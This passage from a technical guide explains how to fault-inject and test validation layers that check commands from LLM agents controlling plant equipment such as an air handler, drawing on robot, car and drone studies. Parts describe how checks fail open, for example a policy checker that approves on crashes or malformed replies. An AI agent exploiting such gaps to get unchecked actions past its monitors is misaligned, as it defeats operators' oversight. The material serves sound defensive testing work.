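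A waiting time does not necessarily limit retries. The governor's half-second wait runs from the last *accepted* command. When the researchers sent 300 commands at twice the permitted rate, it refused 149, almost exactly every second one. The wait limited how often the settings changed, but not how often a proposer could try to change them. The air handler's ten-minute wait has the same gap, so its layer should also count refusals and call a person after, say, three in a row.

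Rosenthal's agent gets two corrections per five-minute cycle when its proposal fails the basic rule checks. If both fail, the system repeats the last accepted target. In the first cycle there is no such target, so the run ends. The simulation gate has the same weakness, and 51 of 200 gated runs ended because it refused the first proposal. In 50 of these, the agent had proposed exactly the specified purity. The specification lay on a safety limit, and the controller's normal overshoot crossed that limit slightly. Rosenthal recommends setting the target slightly inside the limit. Storing a safe starting value before the agent's first command would also give the system a target to use if the gate refused that command.

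### Flags for a guarantee that no longer holds

Sometimes no available command satisfies every limit. If a link carries 10 units and two queues need 6 and 7, any division leaves a shortfall of at least 3 unless the software discards data. The software of Bilal and colleagues then applies a compromise that keeps the shortfall small, reports its size and withdraws the guarantee. Its status flags carry over to the air handler, if its layer also predicts the room temperature from a stated maximum for the servers' heat:

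| Flag | On the network | For the air handler |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | The action meets every limit | The command meets every rule and the prediction stays below 27.0 °C |
| Infeasible | No action meets every limit | The room will pass 27.0 °C even with full cooling |
| Missing envelope | Nobody has declared the most data that can arrive | Nobody has stated the most heat the servers can give off |
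| Missing state bound | The amount of waiting data is unknown | There is no usable room reading |
| Breach | More data arrived than the declared maximum | The servers gave off more heat than the stated maximum |

The network software records a breach separately, because a command can pass every check and still rest on a false assumption. The action may go ahead, but the guarantee does not cover it. For the air handler, a breach would be a good reason to suspend setpoint increases until somebody revises the stated maximum.

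The flags depend on measurements too. Pandey and Küpper fed their planner corrupted activity counts in 30 calls. All 30 plans passed the format check, and six switched on handlers for activity that was not real. A room sensor stuck at 26.2 °C could also leave the air handler's flag at "certified" while the room overheats.

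## How to test a validation layer with injected faults

A room sensor stuck at 26.2 °C can make the air handler's validation layer approve a command it should refuse, without leaving any sign in the layer's log. Engineers can check for this before they connect an agent by making the sensor stick on purpose and sending such a command. The test needs a known true temperature, a fault that actually takes effect, and an expected verdict to compare with the layer's.

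### One test from start to finish

Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a review of robot testing, describe a test case as a starting state, an input, an expected outcome and a state to check afterwards. Fault injection adds a fault to the input:

1. Run the system without a fault and record the commands, readings, verdicts and true state. Engineers call this the golden run.
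2. Choose the fault, its place, onset, duration and size, and write down the right verdict.
3. Repeat the run with only the fault added.
4. Confirm from the records that the fault occurred.
5. Compare the verdicts with the ground truth and with the golden run.

Suppose a simulated room warms by 1 °C an hour and passes 27.0 °C at 14:00. At 14:15, when the room is at 27.25 °C, a script sends a command to raise the setpoint from 18.0 to 18.5 °C. In the golden run, the layer rejects the command. In the second run, the tester subtracts 2.0 °C from the reading between 14:00 and 14:30, so the layer receives 25.25 °C and accepts the command. Nothing else differs between the runs, so the fault caused the false acceptance.

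Each sensor fault takes about one line of code to inject. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) gives formulas for eight of them. If `h(t)` is the healthy signal, an offset is `h(t) + b`, a stuck sensor is `b` and a delay is `h(t − τ)`.

Choosing when a fault starts takes more thought than choosing its formula. A reading that is 2 °C low changes whether a requested rise passes the check only while the room is above 27.0 °C and no higher than 29.0 °C, so the same fault at noon, with the room at 25 °C, would test nothing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same precaution for simulated cars, where faults start near checkpoints and the edges of restricted zones.

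A test can also go wrong without anyone noticing. If the tester changes a data point that the layer does not read, the layer refuses correctly on a healthy reading, and the result looks like a pass. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, guard against this in their simulated tests of robot arms by requiring evidence that the fault reached its target. They sort each run into one of six outcomes:

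- The test equipment failed.
- The records cannot confirm the fault or the result.
- The fault occurred, but the robot never met the danger it was meant to create.
- The robot failed at its task without breaking a safety rule.
- The robot met the danger and handled it safely.
- The robot met the danger and broke a safety rule.

Only the fifth outcome is a pass, though a careless tester would also count the first four. Tian and colleagues also judge safety separately from task success. In 82 valid runs, the robot broke a safety rule while completing the task, for example by letting go of an object before the other arm was ready to take it.

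Testers choose every test and the order of the tests before the first run, so that early results cannot influence later choices. Some control runs use the injection software without injecting any faults, which shows whether the software itself disturbs the robot.

Borghoff and colleagues automatically checked every simulated drone flight. They repeated four of 224 attempts, including one in which the simulated clock never reached the programs. Without the check, such a run could be counted as a success, because a safety board without a clock keeps the drone on the ground and so avoids any collision.

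### Six places to put the fault

| Place | Example for the air handler | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer's data | The agent's copy of the room temperature is 2 °C low | Whether the layer refuses a bad command when its own data are right |
| The layer's data | Only the layer's copy is 2 °C low | Whether the layer can detect an error in its own reading |
| Data both share | The sensor itself reads 2 °C low | Whether anything catches an error that misleads both |
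| The command message | 18.5 °C becomes 23.5 °C on the way | Whether the bounds or the read-back catch the change |
| The layer itself | Its clock stops | Whether a damaged layer accepts or refuses |
| The actuator's response | The chilled-water valve sticks | Whether anyone notices that an accepted command had no effect |

Giving an LLM agent false data tests only whether the layer's rule works on correct data. Suppose the room is at 27.5 °C and the tester tells the agent that it is at 25.5 °C. The agent proposes a rise, and the layer reads 27.5 °C and refuses. If the tester puts the same error in the sensor, the layer reads 25.5 °C and allows the same command. An air handler with one room sensor has this weakness, and tests that falsify only the agent's data can't reveal it.

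Borghoff and colleagues tested shared data by sending forged radar, radio and camera reports of an aircraft that did not exist. The software confirmed the threat in all 20 runs. A mission followed in the ten runs where the supervisor approved it and in none of the ten where the supervisor refused. Because the supervisor was a script, the refusals show that the software launches no mission after a refusal, but not that a person would recognise the forgery.

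The layer can block a changed command message only if the change happens before the check. If 18.5 °C becomes 23.5 °C before the layer receives the message, the step limit catches the error. If the value changes between the layer and the controller, only reading the setpoint back can reveal the error, and by then the controller has already started to act on the wrong value.

Faults in the layer itself can disable one check and leave another working. In the bench test with the frozen clock, the drones' safety board could not detect silent sensors, but it still vetoed commands when a reading showed an obstacle 5 m away, because the distance check does not use the clock. The veto came on average 0.09 seconds after the reading arrived.

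A frozen clock would affect the air handler in two opposite ways. The layer could not detect that its readings were getting old, so it might accept a rise based on an outdated temperature. It would then record that change at the frozen time, so the ten-minute wait would never end and the layer would reject every later command, including commands to cool the room. A test that sent only one command would reveal only one of these effects.

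### Measures and controls

Two rates describe the verdicts:

```
false acceptance rate = bad commands accepted / all bad commands
false rejection rate  = good commands refused / all good commands
```

Whether a command is good or bad depends on the true state. It is easy to use the wrong denominator when calculating error rates. If ten of 1,000 commands are bad and the layer accepts five of them, it has wrongly accepted 0.5% of all commands, but its false acceptance rate is 50% because the denominator is the ten bad commands.

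The *decision delay* is the time from a command's arrival to the verdict. The *time to a safe state* is the time from the onset of the fault until the plant reaches a state it can stay in without further help. The worst value of each matters more than the average. A requirement on the plant should therefore state both how large a deviation is allowed and how long it may last. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026) gives an example in which engine speed may not exceed the demanded value by more than 10% for longer than 500 milliseconds when the pedal signal is implausible.

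Every test campaign has to include valid commands, because a layer that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) compares three methods on 100 unsafe and 83 safe robot tasks. All three blocked every unsafe task, so only the safe tasks showed a difference between them. The paper's own gate, SafeGate, blocked six safe tasks, a false rejection rate of 7%, while GPT-4o blocked 40 (48%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 73 (88%).

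The other control is a run with the layer switched off. *Efficient Fault Injection based on Dynamic HDL Slicing Technique* (2020), a paper about computer chips, calls a fault *critical* if it makes the system fail when the protection is absent. Only critical faults test the protection. Suppose a tester injects 100 faults, 90 of which do no harm even without the layer, and the layer stops five of the other ten. The plant survives 95 of the 100 faults, but the layer has stopped only half of the critical ones.

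A run without the validation layer can also reverse a conclusion about whether the layer helps. In the *OperAItor* trials of Vyas and Mercangöz, the plant stopped 18 times with no agent and 15 times with Llama and an LLM judge. With Llama and no validator, it stopped only 13 times, so the judge does not explain the improvement.

D'Agati and colleagues used both controls when they tested whether a stop command cancels waiting restarts. Most of the restarts went out when they switched the cancellation off, so there were restarts for it to prevent. All the valid restarts still went through when it was on, so the system had not simply stopped releasing commands.

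### A test matrix for the air handler

In these tests, the setpoint starts at 18.0 °C. "Raise" means a request for 18.5 °C, and "lower" means a request for 17.5 °C. The last column follows from the layer's rules.

| Test | True room | Fault | Command | Right response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 °C | None | Raise | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 27.5 °C | None | Raise | Refuse | Refuse |
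| 3 | 27.5 °C | Agent's copy reads 2 °C low | Raise | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4 | 27.5 °C | Layer's copy reads 2 °C low | Raise | Refuse | **Accept** |
| 5 | 27.5 °C | Shared sensor reads 2 °C low | Raise | Refuse | **Accept** |
| 6 | 26.0 °C | Shared sensor reads 2 °C high | Raise | Accept | **Refuse** |
| 7 | 27.5 °C | No reading for five minutes | Lower | Accept | Accept |
| 8 | 25.0 °C | Value becomes 23.5 before the check | Raise | Refuse | Refuse |
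| 9 | 25.0 °C | Value becomes 23.5 after the check | Raise | Accept, then alarm | Accept; alarm only with a read-back |
| 10 | 27.5 °C | Layer's clock and sensor froze at 26.8 °C | Raise | Refuse | **Accept** |
| 11 | 27.5 °C | As in test 10, ten minutes later | Lower | Accept | **Refuse** |
| 12 | 26.5 °C | Valve stuck | Lower | Accept, then alarm | **Accept, no alarm** |

Test 10 assumes that the last change was at least ten minutes before the clock froze.

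Testers have to work out the right response from the true temperature. A tester who used the sensor reading instead would expect the command in test 5 to be accepted, see it accepted, and record a pass. With a single room sensor, no rule can pass tests 4 and 5 without also refusing harmless commands, so these failures are a reason to buy a second sensor rather than rewrite the code.

A full campaign is much larger. Eleven kinds of fault in six places, with five onsets, three durations and three sizes, make 2,970 tests, which would take 62 days of continuous testing at half an hour each in a real room. Some combinations make no sense, and removing them first saves time. Tian and colleagues had 96 combinations of task, robot policy and fault, but only 74 were possible, partly because one of the two policies takes no text instructions and so cannot receive a faulty one. They got valid results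 for 63 of those.

### What zero failures proves

Suppose the layer wrongly accepts a share `p` of the bad commands in a campaign. The chance that `n` independent trials contain no false acceptance is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any `p` for which that chance is below 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),   or about 3/n
```

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out |
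|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 330 | 0.9% |
| 1,100 | 0.27% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

D'Agati and colleagues use a more cautious formula, the Wilson interval, which gives upper limits of 1.2% for 0 of 330 in their stop test and 0.35% for 0 of 1,100 in their pause test. With that formula, a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,840 trials instead of 3,000. A single false acceptance also raises the number of trials needed for that limit, to about 4,700 with the simpler method.

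The trials must also be independent. *CATWAY* (2026), which tests whether robots carry out unsafe instructions, gives a limit of 2.09% for one system configuration with no failures on 142 instructions. Pooling six configurations gives 852 decisions and lowers the limit to 0.35%, but this assumes that the six are independent. They all received the same 142 instructions, and an instruction that causes one configuration to fail may well cause the others to fail too.

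If a tester repeats test 2 from the matrix 3,000 times on a rule-based layer, the layer makes the same comparison each time, so the result gives about as much information as a single trial. Repetition adds information only if something varies that could change the verdict, such as the timing, the noise or the starting temperature.

Even independent trials test only the faults that someone injects. The Airbus filter that failed on Qantas Flight 72 could have passed 3,000 tests with single spikes. The limit of 0.1% would then have been correct for single spikes, but it would not have covered two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

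When there are few enough possible cases, a tester can try them all instead of relying on statistics. The air handler has 81 possible setpoints, spaced 0.1 °C apart, which makes 6,561 pairs of old and new setpoints. A computer can check the step rule on every pair in well under a second.

*SiLR* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated energy systems. It lists 42,410 unsafe single actions in power-network states where two kinds of limit were active at once, and tries each action on several gates. A gate that summed all the violations admitted 17,200 of the actions. A gate that checked only the worst violation admitted 17,663, since an action can overload a second line without worsening the worst overload. A gate that compared each limit separately admitted none. These counts compare the gates fairly, but they are not failure rates, because the list contains every unsafe action once, however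 unlikely an agent is to propose it.

### Choosing the faults

Choosing faults at random is simple but can waste weeks. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults into two industrial driving systems, from NVIDIA and Baidu, and caused no safety hazards. Of the single-bit errors, 1.93% reached the steering, throttle or brakes, and the cars recovered every time. The systems recalculate their commands many times a second and smooth the results, and most moments on the road are not dangerous.

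Their tool, DriveFI, looks for the dangerous moments. It defines a safety margin:

```
δ = d_safe − d_stop
```

The safety margin `δ` is `d_safe`, how far the car can travel without hitting anything, minus `d_stop`, how far it needs to stop. A fault is worth injecting if `δ` is positive without it and would be zero or negative with it. DriveFI predicts this with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how an error in one part of the system affects the others. In one case, another car changes lanes and cuts the margin from 20 m to 2 m. DriveFI then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the cars collide.

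DriveFI picked 561 faults from a list of 98,400 candidates in under four hours. Running the whole list would have taken 615 days. The researchers injected the 561 faults, and 460 of them caused hazards, all in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

These figures also show that finding no hazards in random tests can be misleading. By the 3/n rule, zero hazards in 5,000 random injections puts the hazard rate below 0.06%. Yet at least 460 of the 98,400 listed faults (0.47%) were hazardous, so 5,000 random draws from that list should have included about 23 of them. The random injections evidently came from a milder mix of faults.

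Guided selection has the opposite bias. It finds failures quickly, but because it searches for them, the share of its tests that fail can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in use. A campaign needs guided tests to find weaknesses and random tests, drawn from a stated mix of faults, to estimate the failure rate. For the air handler, a simple form of guidance can be to start each fault when the room is within a few tenths of a degree of 27.0 °C.

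More recently, Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch had LLMs prepare the tests. They gave several models written safety requirements for a car, such as what the car must do when its speed reading is uncertain, and had them choose which of five sensors to disturb. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 97.5%. The F1 score penalises both missed and wrong choices. Phi-4 scored about as well until the prompt held eight examples, when its output no longer followed the required format and its score fell to zero. An engineer still has to choose when the fault starts, which was the hard part in DriveFI.

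In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) go further and have a model write the whole test program from an ordinary driving scenario and the type, timing and severity of a fault. They trained it on 600 combinations of scenario and fault and tested it on 200 others. For a driving system built from separate modules, 68% of an untrained model's programs compiled, and 81% of those ran to the end, so about 55% were usable. Training raised that to about 89%.

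Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that FaultGene cuts the preparation time for one type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes, a factor of 72. The gain for a whole campaign is much smaller, because each run still takes 12 minutes on the test hardware. With 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs, the total time falls from 440 hours to 203. The estimate excludes the work of building the reference runs needed for training.

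The generated tests rank dangers correctly but do not measure them accurately. When the camera lost a tenth of its frames, overtaking was the riskiest manoeuvre in both the generated tests and the engineers' tests, but the car completed it in 62% of the generated runs and 55% of the engineers'. The training also favoured programs in which the fault visibly made the driving worse, so these tests, like DriveFI's, cannot give a failure rate.

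Careful test generation can improve coverage without making each test more dangerous. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, their method tried every possible combination of task, policy and fault in each campaign, but it exposed the robots to danger about as often as random sampling from the valid tests did.

### Simulation, real hardware and the live plant

Most of this work takes place in simulation. Chur and colleagues found 43 papers that dealt mainly with simulated robot tests and 13 that dealt with real ones. In a simulation, the tester can set the true temperature, overheat the room as often as necessary and safely switch the layer off. However, a simulation includes only the effects that somebody modelled.

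Borghoff and colleagues say their drone simulation can test which safety rules trigger and when, but not how accurate real detectors are or how a real supervisor decides. Their safety board took 100 to 190 milliseconds to react to an obstacle, but that delay comes from the simulator and its messaging. The analog circuits they plan to use should react in microseconds.

*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects the real control computer to a simulated plant, so the timing and crashes are real. Yuan and Kurdahi ran driving software on the kind of small computer a car would carry and flipped bits while it ran. Errors in perception did the least damage, those in planning did more, and those in the final control step did the most, because no later step could correct them. For the air handler, this setup would connect the real controller to a simulated room and could show, for instance, that the controller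 rounds 18.5 to 18.

Only a live test includes the real sensor in the real air, and it needs a separate, calibrated thermometer to provide the ground truth. Engineers can run the test without overheating the servers by temporarily lowering the limit from 27.0 to 23.0 °C. The layer can then wrongly accept a command in a room at 23.5 °C, with the interlocks on and a technician present. A handful of such tests can show whether the simulation predicted the right verdicts, but live testing can't supply 3,000 trials.

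### What the safety standards ask for

The main standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly, are IEC 61508 for industry in general and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Both recommend fault injection to show that malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems will not violate the safety requirements, according to *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023). *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020) reports that ISO 26262 "highly recommends" it for integrated circuits. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that ISO 26262 recommends it across the stages of development, so a team that injects faults only into the finished system is starting late.

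Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch inject at most two faults at once, following ISO 26262. Two faults can defeat a vote among three sensors, so tests that inject only one fault at a time would miss that case.

Machine learning fits these standards less easily. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that fault injection can be used on a learned component, but that the method depends on the type of model. It also notes that ISO 26262 treats every test-set failure as serious and requires someone to assess it, whereas learned components normally fail some of their tests. An LLM agent would struggle to meet that requirement, but a rule-based validation layer can, because engineers can trace each wrong verdict in the matrix to a particular rule, reading or missing alarm.

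## Which failures the tests should catch

The air handler's test matrix checks one verdict at a time. But a validation layer is also a program that has to keep running. It can crash and restart, wait for a reply that never comes, or hold messages for a controller it can't reach. These are the main failures to test for:

| Failure | Fault to inject | The layer passes if |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts a command because of a false reading | The room sensor reads 2 °C low in a room at 27.5 °C | It refuses every rise |
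| It accepts a malformed command | Missing fields, NaN, wrong units, unknown targets | It refuses each one and handles the next valid command normally |
| It treats a crash or timeout as approval | Kill or delay each check in turn | No rise reaches the controller |
| A restart renews the hourly allowance | Restart the layer after 2.0 °C of changes | The setpoint moves at most 2.0 °C in any 60 minutes |
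| It locks out valid commands | Inject any fault, then remove it | It accepts cooling throughout and a valid rise within ten minutes of the repair |
| It releases old commands when a fault clears | Cut the link to the controller for 40 minutes | No command from before the repair takes effect |
| The read-back disagrees with the command | Change the stored setpoint, or freeze the valve | It raises an alarm and refuses further rises |
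| The fallback relies on the faulty sensor | Leave the false reading in place after a refusal | The room still returns below 27.0 °C within a stated time |

Testers should take the record of setpoint changes from the controller, because a faulty layer's log may be wrong too.

### False readings and malformed commands

The air handler fails the first test because it has only one room sensor, as the matrix showed. Running the test with increasingly large errors is still useful because it shows how large an error the layer tolerates. In a room at 27.5 °C, the layer begins to accept rises once the sensor reads 0.5 °C low.

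Injecting the error in software does not test the sensor itself. Lion Air flight 610 had a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that an earlier repair had left out of calibration, and nobody noticed. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA required airlines to hold each sensor's vane in position with a fixture and check that the reading was accurate. For the air handler, a technician could warm the sensor to 27.5 °C beside a calibrated thermometer and then send a command to raise the setpoint.

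Malformed commands get through when a program looks for known reasons to refuse and accepts everything else. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, found an example in STORM, a program that writes articles. STORM asks a model to answer "Yes." or "No." to whether a topic is appropriate, but it rejects only replies that begin with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval. Similarly, NaN passes a range check that rejects only values below the minimum or above the maximum, because both comparisons return false.

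Researchers examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call an LLM and act on its reply. For each place, they listed what the program should check, based on a description of its purpose that left out the existing checks, and then compared the list with the code. At 82% of the places, the program had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement on the list. Many programs checked that a reply had the right format without checking that the action it named was one of the available actions.

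Most of these gaps were harmless, because a later check stopped the error or the value never reached anything important. The researchers identified 60 exploitable weaknesses and triggered 38 of them. A small code change stopped all 38. These programs mostly write code, browse the web or do research, so the percentages may not apply to plant software. The results still suggest that a layer needs testing, because the number of checks in it is a poor measure of how well it works.

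### A crash or timeout treated as approval

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has an optional checker that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. According to Weng and colleagues, the checker returns "allow" if the reply is empty, if the program can't interpret it or if the request fails. Two later guards would block the action if the checker crashed, but they aren't triggered because the checker returns an ordinary approval. Testing the guards separately would not reveal this, so a tester has to make the checker fail and see whether the command reaches the end of the chain.

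Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four rule-based gates in front of an agent that changes airline bookings in a simulation. They deliberately let the agent's action go ahead if a gate crashes, so that a bug in the gate cannot block a legitimate change. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a crash in the air handler's checking layer should block any rise in the setpoint. Operators then need another way to lower the setpoint until the layer is working again.

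A tester should stop the layer before the check, between the check and the write, and just after the write, and should also try starting the plant without the layer. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend configuring a robot's start-up and monitoring software so that their gate is a mandatory part of the route to the actuators. Ordinary commands then can't reach the actuators if the gate isn't running.

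### A restart that renews the allowance

Suppose the air handler's layer keeps its record of past changes only in memory. The setpoint starts at 16.0 °C, the agent uses its full hourly allowance between 10:00 and 10:30, and the layer crashes and restarts at 10:34.

| Time | Event | Setpoint | Real change in the past hour | Layer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | Fourth rise | 18.0 °C | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
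| 10:34 | Restart | 18.0 °C | 2.0 °C | 0.0 °C |
| 10:35 | Fifth rise | 18.5 °C | 2.5 °C | 0.5 °C |
| 10:45 | Sixth rise | 19.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 10:55 | Seventh rise | 19.5 °C | 3.5 °C | 1.5 °C |

The layer should have refused all three later rises, because the next permitted one was at 11:00. It also accepted the fifth rise only five minutes after the fourth, because the restart erased the time of the last change.

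Repeated restarts are worse. If the layer restarts every minute and accepts one command after each restart, the setpoint can go from 16 to 24 °C in 15 minutes instead of three and a half hours. An agent could cause this by accident if its malformed commands crash the layer and another program automatically restarts it.

If the layer has lost the hourly total but kept the time of the last change, a test at 10:35 won't reveal the fault, because the ten-minute wait will still block the rise. A command at 10:40 tests the hourly limit alone. To test the wait alone, the tester can restart the layer after a single change and send another command five minutes later.

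The original MCAS had a similar flaw in its reset. Boeing's revised version can act again only after the aircraft has returned to a low angle of attack. Similarly, the air handler's allowance should renew only as time passes.

Saving the record to disk solves most of the problem, but the layer also has to save it at the right moment. If it changes the setpoint first and crashes before recording the change, the agent gets an extra 0.5 °C. If it records the change first and crashes before making it, the agent loses 0.5 °C of its allowance, which is the safer mistake when the command is a rise. Ma and Wu (2026), in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, apply such a rule to the computing budget of a simulated training program. At every entry in the program's log, they require

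```
settled + in flight ≤ budget
```

For the air handler, `settled` would be the changes confirmed in the past hour, `in flight` would be any change the layer has recorded but not confirmed, and `budget` would be 2.0 °C. After a restart, the layer can check whether the unconfirmed change happened by reading the controller's setpoint.

The layer should do this before trying the change again. Sending *set the supply air to 18.0 °C* twice has the same result as sending it once, but sending *raise the supply air by 0.5 °C* twice can raise the temperature by 1.0 °C. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a design that limits the resources an LLM agent can consume, doesn't let an agent repeat an action with an unknown outcome until trusted data show what happened. It also keeps one count of recovery attempts, which an agent cannot reset by changing its identity. The air handler's allowance should similarly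 be tied to the setpoint, so that restarting the agent under a new name doesn't renew the allowance.

Ma and Wu tested recovery by crashing their program at 24 points in each of ten simulated runs. The program recovered the correct result in all 240 tests, but in 30 of them it repeated a call to its planner. This did no harm, because the planner always gives the same answer and the call affected nothing outside the simulation. With real equipment, a repeated call might move something twice. A tester should therefore compare both the final setpoint and every write to the controller with the golden run.

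### Valid commands that no longer get through

One wrong refusal can cause many more. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested formally verified rules for agents that use software tools. In its medical tasks, the rules blocked the registration of new patients, and most later calls failed because the patient did not exist. The air handler's layer would get stuck in a similar way if it refused every command until a read-back succeeded but could get a read-back only by executing a command. Testing isolated commands might not reveal this, so some tests should cover a whole day of normal operation.

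Testers should also count correct and incorrect refusals separately for each rule. In the airline simulation, the four gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat gave almost the same improvement. One gate produced nearly all of that improvement. It was right all 161 times it refused a command, while another gate's refusals were right only 5% of the time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the combined result would have hidden this difference.

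Testing for a lockout matters most just after a repair. A damaged record, such as a stored NaN or a change dated in the future, can keep the layer rejecting commands long after the sensor or clock is working again.

### Old commands that arrive late

Suppose the air handler's layer loses its connection to the controller at 13:55. It can no longer read the current setpoint, so it should refuse commands. Instead, it uses its own record of the setpoint and accepts rises to 18.5, 19.0, 19.5 and 20.0 °C between 14:00 and 14:30. These commands wait in a queue until the connection returns at 14:35. All four then reach the controller within a second, the first of them 35 minutes after it was approved, and the setpoint jumps by 2.0 °C, four times the permitted step.

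To pass, the layer must discard the queue and leave the setpoint at 18.0 °C until it has checked a new command against a fresh reading. The test should include a stop during the outage to check that older commands don't restart the equipment afterwards. Ma and Wu tested 30 requests to stop their simulated program. The program stopped each time and resumed only after someone explicitly cleared the stop.

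### A read-back that confirms the wrong thing

A read-back can agree with the command even though the equipment has not moved. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that it was closed. The President's Commission on the accident found that the indicator light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve.

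According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. NRC's *Task II.D: Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records that, after the accident, the NRC called for plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room.

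The air handler's test matrix already includes a stuck chilled-water valve and a setpoint that changes after the check. With the stuck valve, the setpoint is correct, so only the supply-air temperature or a valve position sensor can reveal the fault. A further test blocks the write, so the controller keeps the old setpoint. A layer that reads back its own stored copy of the setpoint will miss this failure.

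### Fallbacks that need the failed sensor

If the air handler has a fallback that lowers the setpoint whenever the room sensor reads above 26.5 °C, a sensor stuck at 25.5 °C will keep the fallback from starting. A tester who removes the fault as soon as the layer refuses a command will miss this failure, so the false reading has to stay in place until the room is safe or the test has failed.

Drone software often mishandles sensor faults. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 394 bug reports for ArduPilot and PX4 from 2016 to 2019. Removing duplicates, vague reports and other irrelevant cases left 215 bugs. Sensor failures triggered 44 of these (20%), but 40% of the bugs that caused crashes. About a third of the 44 had serious results, such as a crash or a drone flying away, and almost half were reproducible with default settings.

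The researchers then built a tool, also called Avis, that switches off sensors during simulated flights. It concentrates on the moments when a drone changes mode, for instance from flying to landing, because developers often write fault handling with one mode in mind. In one case, the motion sensors failed when the drone was less than two metres above the ground. The drone could have finished landing, but its fallback was to fly home using GPS. GPS measures altitude accurately enough for normal flight but not for a manoeuvre that close to the ground, and the drone crashed.

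The landing lasted less than four seconds of an 80-second flight. Taylor and colleagues estimate that random injection would need nearly ten hours to have a 98% chance of triggering the crash, whereas Avis found it within an hour. With two hours for each test flight, Avis found 165 unsafe situations and random injection found five. The researchers' own version of the DriveFI method found two, or 70 when they gave it Avis's search order. Avis revealed ten previously unknown bugs, two of which the developers had reproduced by publication.

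Some failures occur only when two faults are present. In one known PX4 bug, a drone could cope with losing either GPS or its battery sensor, but it flew away after losing both.

Avis only simulates sensors that stop working and report the failure. It does not inject false readings, so software could pass all its tests and still act on readings from a stuck sensor. Its choice of when to start faults is more widely useful. For the air handler, a tester should start faults when the controller switches between day and night schedules, when a technician puts it in manual mode, and when the layer switches to its fallback.

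### False obstacles and altered trajectories

Two campaigns with simulated cars tested validation layers against false data and faulty plans. Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues (2025), in *DURA-CPS*, had a small Llama model choose manoeuvres at a crossing without traffic lights. A rule-based monitor checked each manoeuvre for possible collisions, and an emergency brake took over if the monitor found one. In some runs, the researchers added an obstacle that did not exist. In others, they made a real car appear to be driving more dangerously than it was. They ran each scenario 15 times:

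| Scenario | Runs with a warning | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Light traffic, false obstacle | 13 | 1 |
| Moderate traffic | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate traffic, altered trajectory | 9 | 3 |

The model braked or swerved to avoid the false obstacle, although its camera images showed nothing there. Warnings increased sharply, but the monitor often warned about how abruptly the model braked, so the increase doesn't show that it detected the false data. The emergency brake was an odd response to abrupt braking, because it also stops the car abruptly. It uses the same collision rules as the monitor, so a mistake in those rules would affect both.

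With the altered trajectory, the car also got stuck in three of the 15 runs because it never found a gap that looked safe. Those runs ended only when time ran out. A test that counted only collisions would have recorded them as successes, although they were lockouts.

The increases in collisions, from zero to one and from one to three, are small enough to be due to chance. The campaign also had no runs with the brake switched off, so Srinivasan and colleagues could not measure how many collisions the brake had prevented. They judged from inspecting near misses that it had prevented some.

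*Alpha* (2026), a fault-injection study of robot arms, compared an LLM planner with a flawless scripted planner. When the gripper slipped or the arm could not make the required movement, both planners failed in exactly the same runs. Without the scripted planner, the researchers might have blamed the LLM for hardware faults.

### Safe commands that ruin the mission

A car can avoid every collision and still fail its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, a simulated car must pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach its destination within a fuel or time limit. The researchers injected faults into the planner's commands that could be safe for the car but make the mission impossible, such as skipping a checkpoint, entering a restricted zone or taking too slow a route.

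They ran each type of monitor 108 times. The table shows four of the six configurations:

| Monitor | Impossible missions detected | Missions completed | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| Predicts collisions only | 0% | 48% | 2.8 |
| Checks the mission's current state | 41% | 44% | 30.3 |
| Predicts collisions and the mission's future | 59% | 73% | 5.4 |

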